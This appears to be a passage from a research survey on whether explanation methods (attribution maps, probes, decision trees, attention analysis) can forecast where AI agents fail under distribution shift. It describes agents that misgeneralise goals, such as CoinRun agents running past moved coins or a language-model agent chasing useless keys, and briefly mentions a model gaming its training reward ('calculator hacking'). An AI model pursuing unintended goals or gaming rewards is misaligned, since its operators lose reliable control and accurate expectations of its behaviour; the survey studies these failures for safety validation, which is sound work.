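# What explanation methods reveal about where autonomous AI agents fail and how they generalise

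## What is a failure region, and how could an explanation reveal one?

An AI agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in an environment. Examples include game-playing programs, robot controllers, and language models that browse the web or edit files for a user. Before an organisation lets an agent act without a person approving each step, someone has to judge where it will fail, including in untested situations. Most of the evidence comes from testing. Explanation methods, which are techniques for explaining why a system behaves as it does, could add to this evidence, because knowing why an agent succeeds on familiar cases may help predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. Researchers have tried this with game-playing programs, small neural networks, robots and language-model agents.

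### Agents, trajectories and failure regions

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent and its environment as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, updates its memory and chooses an action using its policy, the rule for choosing actions from memory. The action changes the environment, which produces the next observation. The record of one run is called a trajectory. Chance can enter at every step, but Déletang and colleagues represent all of it with a random seed, so a starting condition (the task, the initial state of the world and the seed) determines the whole trajectory.

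Engineers who validate aircraft and self-driving cars define failure on the same picture. For Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a failure is any violation of a stated requirement. For two aircraft, the requirement might be that they never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Write x for a starting condition, τ(x) for the trajectory that follows from it and ψ for the requirement. In the strict sense, the failure region is the set

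F = {x : τ(x) breaks ψ}

and the failure probability is the weight of F under the deployment distribution, which is the mix of starting conditions that the agent will meet in use.

Nobody knows the seed in advance, so in practice it is more useful to define a failure region loosely, as a set of situations that can be described by what they have in common and in which the agent fails much more often than elsewhere. If such a region makes up 2% of the situations in deployment and the agent fails in half of them, the region contributes one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

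In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2 it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The failure region here is "expressions without unknowns", a description that also covers expressions nobody has tested.

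A single failed run is weak evidence of a failure region. Suppose two agents each fail 10% of the time. Agent A fails every attempt at 10 tasks out of 100 and never fails the rest, while agent B fails one attempt in ten at every task. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these agents, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They therefore ran each task five times and scored an agent's consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task. With enough repeats, agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.64. An operator can avoid giving agent A the ten tasks it fails. Agent B has only run-level failures, meaning failures of one attempt at a task that other attempts complete, and no description of the task will predict them. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models they tested, so many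 apparent weak spots in current agents may be chance failures on a single run.

Searching for failures is not enough to identify a failure region either. Methods that search for a counterexample stop at one failure or one type of failure. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) tries to overcome this limitation by sampling from the whole distribution of failing trajectories. But even a large sample lacks a high-level description of the failures, according to the Stanford thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*. An explanation could supply that description.

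### Lack of competence and the wrong goal

Many failure regions arise from distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations in which an agent is trained and tested and those in which it is used. Situations like those in training and testing are called in-distribution, and situations that differ from them systematically are called out-of-distribution. An agent can fail under distribution shift in two different ways.

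Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure with one agent. In a simulated 3D world, it had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while accompanied by an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map because it lacked competence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around the obstacles and followed the bot, repeatedly collecting penalties even though its observations included them. It had learned to follow its partner, which during training meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

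Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) formalised the idea in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the hypothesis that the agent is optimising some reward with the hypothesis that it is a device following an unoptimised rule. Under their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are more probable, on average, under the first hypothesis. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. Otherwise they would count the failure as one of capability.

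The distinction matters for repairs. If an agent plans with a faulty model of the world, a better model will usually make it more competent. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that the same improvement can make matters worse if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal. In practice the two failures are often hard to separate, since pursuing a wrong goal in a real setting may also make an agent incompetent, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes. In-distribution tests are little help in telling them apart, because agents with different goals will pass the same tests if those goals lead to the same actions throughout training.

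### What testing misses

Suppose a region holds 0.1% of the cases in a test distribution and the agent fails on every case inside it. A set of 1,000 independent tests has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing the region entirely. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. If the agent fails on only half the cases in the region, the chance that 1,000 tests find no failure rises to 61%. Even when 1,000 tests do hit the region, more often than not they hit it only once, and one failed test looks much like a run-level failure.

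This would be tolerable if the region stayed at 0.1% of cases. But the same region could hold 10% of deployment cases, say because most customers in one country write dates in a format that the testers rarely used. The agent would then fail on at least one case in ten, rather than the roughly one in a thousand estimated from the tests. More tests from the same distribution would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate on that distribution, not in deployment.

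Evaluations can also miss rare failures because they cover far fewer queries than deployment does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They estimated how likely each test query was to draw out a bad response, even if it had not done so yet, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. However, the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it does not address distribution shift.

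Williams and colleagues at OpenAI addressed shift directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and observed rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for what they call calculator hacking, a form of gaming the training reward, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2. They attributed the error mainly to a simulated environment that did not match the real one. This problem is a particular concern for agents, because they depend on tools whose state is hard to reproduce.

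Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, can find a failure region that random tests would miss. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) stress in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it doesn't estimate how often ordinary inputs fall in that region.

### The explanation methods

Some methods need only an agent's inputs and outputs. A behaviour summary condenses many trajectories into a few clips or a short description that show how the agent typically acts. Its value depends on which trajectories went into it. With a counterfactual edit, an analyst changes one part of the input or transcript and runs the model again to see whether the behaviour changes. In a simulator, the analyst can make the change partway through a run. Déletang and colleagues do this by rewinding a trajectory, altering the state at one step and running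 the agent again from there. They argue that watching an agent is not enough to find out what drives it, because when two cues always occur together, an analyst has to separate them to see which one the agent responds to.

Language models also produce written reasoning, either before they act or afterwards as a justification. This is the easiest explanation to collect and read, but it may leave out or misstate what determined the action.

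An attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap, scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to an output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier criticism and describes heatmaps as aids to intuition that often yield no claim a test could refute.

The remaining methods work on activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether the current run will end in failure. It needs labelled examples of that property, so someone must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It is a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People then try to name the features, but the names do not always hold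 for other kinds of data. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

Other tools turn activations into text, such as a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe another model's activation in ordinary prose. Anyone can read the description, but it is also a model's output and can be wrong. Circuit analysis tries to trace the computation. Researchers work out which internal components pass information to which others, then disable or alter those components to see whether the output changes as expected. This is the most detailed of these methods and usually the most laborious.

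### Forecast, warning and diagnosis

An explanation can help before deployment, during a run or after a failure, and the requirements differ each time. Forecasting a failure region before deployment is the most demanding use, because the explanation has to identify situations in which nobody has yet seen the agent fail. One test bed for this is small networks trained on bracket strings that two different rules fit equally well. Warning during a run is less demanding, because a monitor only has to detect that the run is going badly while there is still time to stop it, and does not have to explain why. After a failure, investigators know what happened and want to find the cause.

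Success in one use does not carry over to the others. A probe trained on past failures may give good warnings of similar ones but miss a new kind. Analysts diagnose a failure after it has happened, so they know which step to examine, and they can often find several plausible causes. Their diagnosis becomes a forecast only when they specify other situations in which they expect the agent to fail, and someone then tests the agent in them.

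### Explanations as predictions

That suggests a standard for all three uses: an explanation should improve predictions of behaviour in unseen cases. This is usually called counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer is correct. In the paper's tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, readers' inferences on yes-or-no questions were right only about 80% of the time, and explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to more accurate inferences.

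An accuracy figure of that sort does not show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have guessed well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had five predictor models guess how another model would answer a slightly altered question, once with its explanation of the original answer and once without. The difference is the uplift, the gain over a predictor that has everything except the tool under test. They divide it by the room for improvement:

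normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, which is a normalised gain of 25%. Mayne and colleagues measured gains of 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read them guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

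These were single yes-or-no decisions, mostly about tabular records such as patients' symptoms, with at most two details changed. The gain may not extend to an agent's trajectory, which may run to hundreds of steps. It may not even extend to open-ended prompts, where *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no uplift from the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models. The choice of predictor also matters, because language models standing in for human readers can make their predictions without using the explanation, a problem named in the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). Comparing predictions with and without the explanation avoids crediting it for those predictions, but a good explanation can then look worthless if the predictor doesn't use it.

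### Scoring a prediction of failure

When the prediction is a risk score for each run, we can check two properties. The first is whether failures get higher scores than successes. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Suppose a monitor gives two failed runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

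The other property is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a monitor assigns a 20% risk of failure to each of 50 runs, about 10 should fail. If 25 fail, its risk estimates are too low, regardless of its AUROC.

Neither property implies the other. Dividing all five scores above by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but makes the stated risks far too low. A monitor that gave each of the five runs a 40% risk would be perfectly calibrated, because two of the five failed, but it would not help in deciding which runs to stop. When Rabanser and colleagues asked real agents to rate their own confidence after each task, recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. The recent models were also better at telling their successes from their failures on simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve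 web browsing and files.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare failures are. Suppose 10 runs in 10,000 fail, and a monitor flags 8 of them along with 10% of the successful runs. Its AUROC would be respectable, but 999 of the 1,007 runs it flagged would be successful.

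## Can explanations show what an agent in a game or simulation has learned to pursue?

Games and simulations are good places to check an explanation of what an agent is pursuing, because a researcher can move the supposed goal and see whether the agent follows it. The best-known case is CoinRun, a simple platform game. In each level the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In the normal game the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the normal game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

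An agent can collect the coin in many levels without having learned to pursue it. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels because the coin happened to be on its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, it learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. However, a few such levels may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1, a share α of training levels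 separates the true goal from a proxy goal such as reaching the end, and training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly and does badly on every level that separates the two goals. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on the network and the algorithm.

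Langosco and colleagues did not need to examine the agent's internals to find the CoinRun failure. They suspected a particular confusion and built levels to test for it. An explanation method would be more useful if it could identify the confusion before anyone suspected it.

### What attributions revealed about CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already looked inside a CoinRun agent. Besides its policy, their network had a value function, which estimates the chance of reaching the coin, with a small discount for delay. They traced the value estimate back to a hidden layer that detects objects. If a is the list of activations in that layer and F(a) is the value estimate that the rest of the network computes from it, the attribution to each activation is

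aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(ta)/∂aᵢ dt

The method in effect raises all the activations from zero to their actual levels and adds up what each one contributes along the way. The contributions sum to F(a) − F(0), which is the value estimate minus a constant. Coins usually contributed positively, and enemies and buzzsaws negatively.

The trained agent failed about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues examined some of these failures step by step and could usually tell what had gone wrong. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted into the buzzsaw. They were explaining failures they had already seen, and they call their published examples cherry-picked.

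The researchers also tested whether the network relies on its buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws. If it does, deleting that feature should make the agent hit buzzsaws and cause few other failures. Over 10,000 levels, the deletion raised buzzsaw failures from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaws caused it to fail on 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. The explanation was correct but incomplete. It also predicted how a damaged agent would behave on ordinary levels, which is easier than predicting how an undamaged agent will behave on unusual ones.

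The attributions were misleading about how the agent would respond to a moved coin. They showed coins raising the value estimate, so a reader would expect the agent to go and get them. Yet the model that Hilton and colleagues published also runs past a moved coin, at least in a slightly different version of the game. One reason is that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the sight of the end should raise the value estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The results are much the same on ordinary levels, so the coin's contribution is little help in predicting what happens when the coin and wall are separated. Hilton and colleagues raised this possibility to explain some odd signs in their attributions, but did not go on to move the coin.

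Langosco and colleagues later found that the value function and the policy in their agents had learned different proxies. The value function favoured a location, while the policy favoured moving right. An accurate account of the value function can therefore be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

### Testing an explanation by intervention

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used attribution maps on agents that play Atari games, and reported that the maps show whether an agent decides for the right or wrong reasons. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used such maps and found many of the resulting explanations untestable. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis about what would happen if the game were different. For instance, if an agent supposedly watches an enemy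 in order to avoid it, removing the enemy should change the agent's path. After testing three types of map on Atari games, they concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining, which implies that researchers can use a map to choose an experiment but still need to run it.

Déletang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on two agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lies at the end of one arm, and the floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained in mazes where the type of floor always indicated the pill's side. Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and side. Both agents nearly always reach the pill in mazes like those agent A trained in.

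The researchers then set the pill's position independently of the floor. To estimate how often an agent turns left when an experimenter puts the pill on the left, they used

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

where the sum runs over the two floor types and "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets instead of merely observing. Agent A almost always turned left on one type of floor and right on the other, wherever the pill was. Averaging over two equally common floors therefore gives a probability of about one half. The estimates below come from 1,000 runs, and each cell gives the figures for the two sides of the maze.

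| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns towards the pill in the original mazes | 0.996, 0.987 | 0.996, 0.996 |
| Turns towards the pill when the experimenter sets its position | 0.536, 0.473 | 0.996, 0.996 |
| Turns to the side that the floor indicates when the experimenter sets the floor | 0.996, 0.987 | 0.515, 0.497 |

To get the second row, the experimenters only had to know which goal they intended. They could see that agent A was not following the pill without knowing what it was following. To get the third row, they had to think of the floor, and Déletang and colleagues warn that finding the misleading cue can be much harder. Analysts need the cue to describe the failure region, which here consists of mazes where the floor points away from the pill. Once the analysts knew the cue, they could predict agent A's choice for any combination of floor and pill. Similarly, moving the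 coin in CoinRun exposed the failure, but it took further experiments to establish that the agents were heading right and not towards the wall.

### An agent that defied explanation

Attempts to explain an agent sometimes fail because the agent behaves inconsistently. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to explain an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level. It would approach an enemy and then turn into a side street at the last moment, which looked like clever play. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have carried on". But when they tested the agent in altered situations, its reactions followed no consistent pattern.

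After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect the agent instead of their software. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other places. The score fell sharply every time, even when the change made the game no harder. The agent had memorised good actions for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for choosing actions in other situations. Although its play had looked purposeful, it failed because it lacked competence, not because it had learned the wrong goal.

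The problems with the explanations were themselves a sign of poor generalisation. Hilton and colleagues found a similar link between interpretability and generalisation when they varied the number of CoinRun levels used in training. Agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers judged an average of 20% of their features interpretable. With 100,000 training levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. The judgements were subjective, and the researchers could partly guess which network they were looking at.

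A lack of sensible explanations may therefore be a sign of memorisation or of a bad tool, which is what Druce and colleagues assumed at first. It also does not show in which situations the agent will fail. Sensible explanations are not reliable evidence that an agent will generalise, either. Hilton's main agent had readable features and completed nearly every ordinary level, but it still ran past coins that had been moved.

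### A policy short enough to read

Researchers can also train a policy that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. They often train a neural network first and then fit a tree to imitate it, but the tree can behave quite differently from the network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a pendulum-balancing task, where scores closer to zero are better. A network scored −191, while two trees fitted to networks scored −1,251 and −854, so reading either tree would reveal little about the network's policy. The paper's own method, SYMPOL, trains the tree itself, so people can read the same policy that the agent follows. It scored −323.

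Marton and colleagues read the decision tree that a SYMPOL agent had learned in DistShift, a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. The agent solved the grid consistently, but its tree amounted to two rules: keep the cell on the left empty, which in this grid means following the wall, and do not step into lava. Neither rule involved heading for the goal, so they concluded that the agent had not learned the task. They then moved the goal and lava, and the agent got stuck. After they retrained it on randomised grids, it solved them, and the new tree included tests for the goal.

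This is the clearest forecast among the cases where researchers examined a policy directly. The researchers read the tree before the test and identified where the policy would fail, in grids where following the wall does not lead to the goal. But this is a single case, in an environment built to test for misgeneralisation, so they knew what kind of mistake to look for. They do not report how often people who read such trees predict failures correctly. Neural-network policies also failed in the altered grids, so moving the goal would have exposed the problem without a tree, although the tree gave the researchers a reason to move it.

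Readable decision trees do not yet scale to the agents that organisations most want to use. SYMPOL's trees had 50.5 nodes on average, which a person can study in a few minutes. They performed about as well as neural networks in most of the grid worlds, but on a simulated lunar landing they scored −57 against a network's 241. An earlier method, VIPER, used trees of about 1,000 nodes, which suit automatic verification better than reading. Marton (2026) acknowledges in his thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text.

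The inputs are part of the difficulty. The DistShift tree can test whether a nearby cell contains lava because the environment labels its objects. A CoinRun agent receives pixels, and a tree of tests on single pixels would not read like a rule about coins. A neural network could detect the objects and pass them to a tree, but then the network, an important part of the policy, would be unreadable.

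### What training history predicts

Researchers can also predict an agent's goals without looking inside it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal, and others had two in succession. In some training runs, the maze also contained an unrewarded distractor object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first in 100 runs per pair. Some of the colours and shapes were new to the agents.

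The agents' choices in these mazes were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the difference between two scores to estimate the probability that the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Describing an agent as having preferences therefore helps to predict what it does in this setting.

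Their main model predicts those preferences from the training history. It gives an object with features φ (its colour and shape) the value φ · Sw. Here w is a list of ten numbers that changes during simulated training, and S is a fixed matrix that describes how readily the network learns each feature and how it confuses one feature with another. Training on a goal φ raises that goal's value to a fixed level, 1/τ. If all values start at zero and training runs to completion, another object φ′ ends up with the value

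v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

With the matrix that Brown and Young fitted, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value, but a red ring only about 25%. The agent should therefore prefer objects that share the cross's shape over those that share its colour, and their agents generally did. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. An agent trained first on a blue object and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects.

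The model predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% after an adjustment to ignore runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7%, so information about the earlier stage clearly improved the predictions. The order of the stages mattered much less. These percentages are for the agents that the researchers used to fit the model. For training histories left out of the fitting, they instead report a measure of prediction error, which was 0.153, compared with 0.151 on the fitted data and 0.368 for guessing. The model therefore predicts new histories of the same kind almost as well as the fitted ones.

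The model made these forecasts without using the behaviour of the agents concerned, but Brown and Young first had to observe hundreds of similar agents in the same mazes. A developer with one large, expensive agent has no such group to observe. The study also covers only one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. It still sets a useful baseline for tools that read an agent's activations. A developer usually knows how an agent was trained, so such a tool helps only if it improves on predictions made from that knowledge.

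### Decoding a language-model agent's map and plans

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to study a language model, which is too complex to read as a 50-node tree and has a training history far too long to summarise in ten numbers. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a grid written out as text. It could see the whole grid and moved one step at a time. A small neural network probe could identify the contents of about 70% to 76% of cells from the model's activations, and it placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average. A linear probe identified only 39% of cells in the same setting.

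Arghal and colleagues used the decoded map to test whether the agent's suboptimal moves came from mistaken beliefs or from lacking the goal. They checked whether each of these moves would have been optimal if the grid had matched the decoded map. On average, 57.9% would have been, which suggests that the agent was often pursuing the right goal with an imprecise idea of where things were.

That figure is hard to interpret without a control. There are only four possible moves, so any map that puts the agent or the goal slightly out of place will make some bad moves look sensible. Across all moves, the decoded map was a worse guide than the real grid, which is visible without a probe. The agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5% of the time and on the real grid about 87% of the time. The map may help to explain mistakes after they happen, but the study does not show that it would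 help to predict them.

The researchers also tried to decode the model's plans from its activations. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded just after the model finished its written reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, using activations recorded before the reasoning. That is far above the 0.1% expected by chance, but too low to give much warning of where the agent is going. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes decode. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal had moved, changing a single layer had no effect on the model's choices, and they had to change every layer at once to alter them.

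The clearest sign of an unintended goal came when the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a much smaller agent, which was rewarded only for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it collected them all before opening the last chests. Both teams discovered the attraction to keys by changing what was in the maze and watching where the agent went.

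## Can a model's internals on familiar inputs predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones?

The models in this section classify strings, answer single questions or label images. None of them is an agent that takes a series of actions, but they give the cleanest tests of forecasting, because with a small network and an artificial task, researchers know exactly which inputs are familiar, can train hundreds of copies, and can write down in advance the rules a copy might have learned.

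### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up properly. Write o(j) and c(j) for the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, and n for the length of the string:

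counting rule: o(n) = c(n)

nesting rule: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, but the unfamiliar test strings satisfied only the counting rule. For example, in "))((", the values of o(j) − c(j) are −1, −2, −1, 0. The last value is zero, so the string satisfies the counting rule, but earlier values are negative, so it violates the nesting rule.

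| String | Kind | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | familiar | true | true |
| (()( | familiar | false | false |
| ))(( | unfamiliar | true | false |
|)( | unfamiliar | true | false |

All the models labelled at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind correctly, but their labels for the unfamiliar ones varied widely. Sixty-six models labelled every unfamiliar string true, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight labelled at least 90% of them false, including three that labelled them all false. In some cases, changing only the order of the training data or the random initial weights shifted the share labelled false by more than 90 percentage points.

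### Forecasting the rule from attention

A transformer's attention heads move information between positions in the input. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, and draws more information from positions with more weight. These models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined how each head divides its weight there.

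Position j is a violation if o(j) < c(j). In "))((", the first three positions are violations and the last is not. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold puts all the violations on one side and all the other positions on the other. Li and colleagues class a head as hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. This classification needs no unfamiliar strings, because many familiar strings have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and so can contain violations.

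The forecast is that a model with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nesting rule, meaning that it will classify more than half of the unfamiliar strings as false. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule. However, 32% of the models that followed the rule had no hierarchical head, so the forecast missed them. Models with a single layer had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

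Training settings were an even better guide when the researchers had data on similar models. A predictor given only a model's depth, number of heads and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) reached an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out models, compared with 0.85 for the hierarchical-head rule. But when the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the predictor's training data, its AUROC fell to 0.54, which is close to guessing, while the head rule still reached 0.73. Developers often change training settings from one model to the next, so the second comparison is closer to their situation.

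Li and colleagues also tested 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. On the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first wrongly produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?". The researchers looked for attention heads that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Models with such a head were more likely to use the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings could not have predicted which ones would use the correct rule.

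### Heads that hinder the rule they predict

To test whether the heads implement the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in a model spread its weight evenly, then reran the model on the unfamiliar strings. This ablation erases the tracking of violations, so the model should follow the rule less if the heads implement it.

The effect of ablating a head depended on its type. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the string ends on a violation, and otherwise give more weight to the remaining brackets. The presence of either type predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule. Ablating violation-detecting heads made models follow the rule less, as expected, but ablating sign-matching heads made models follow it more, which means those heads had been suppressing the rule.

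This reversal depends on which strings Li and colleagues used to class the heads. It held when they classed heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations. When they classed heads on familiar strings, as the forecast does, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed behaviour by less than a percentage point on average. They therefore describe the reversal as a proof of existence, not a general result.

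An interpretation is causally faithful if changing the component it describes changes the behaviour in the way the interpretation implies. It is predictive if it improves forecasts of behaviour on new inputs. An interpretation can be predictive without being causally faithful when training produces both the component and the behaviour, much as low air pressure produces both a falling barometer and a storm. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads either are side effects of learning the nesting rule or malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

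The ablations also show that a causal test on familiar inputs can mislead. Making all the attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so that test alone would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered. But a model's drop in accuracy on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the change on unfamiliar ones.

### A rule that nobody had listed

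Eighteen models followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket, so "())(" was true and "))((" was false. This shortcut would label only 75% of familiar strings correctly, but these models labelled at least 99% correctly. They must therefore have used another method on familiar strings and the shortcut only on unfamiliar ones.

All 18 were among the 30 single-layer models trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is a circuit left over from early in training, which later learning suppressed on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many single-layer models that ended up with the counting rule seem to have used the shortcut earlier in training. Weight decay tends to remove circuits that a model no longer needs, which would explain why no model trained with it kept the shortcut.

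The researchers found this group by plotting the models' answers to unfamiliar strings, not by examining their attention. The hierarchical-head rule correctly implies that these models do not follow the nesting rule. But an analyst who knew of only the nesting and counting rules would have expected counting, and would have been wrong about all of the unfamiliar strings that start with a closing bracket, about 55% of the total.

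### Predicting whether an answer is correct

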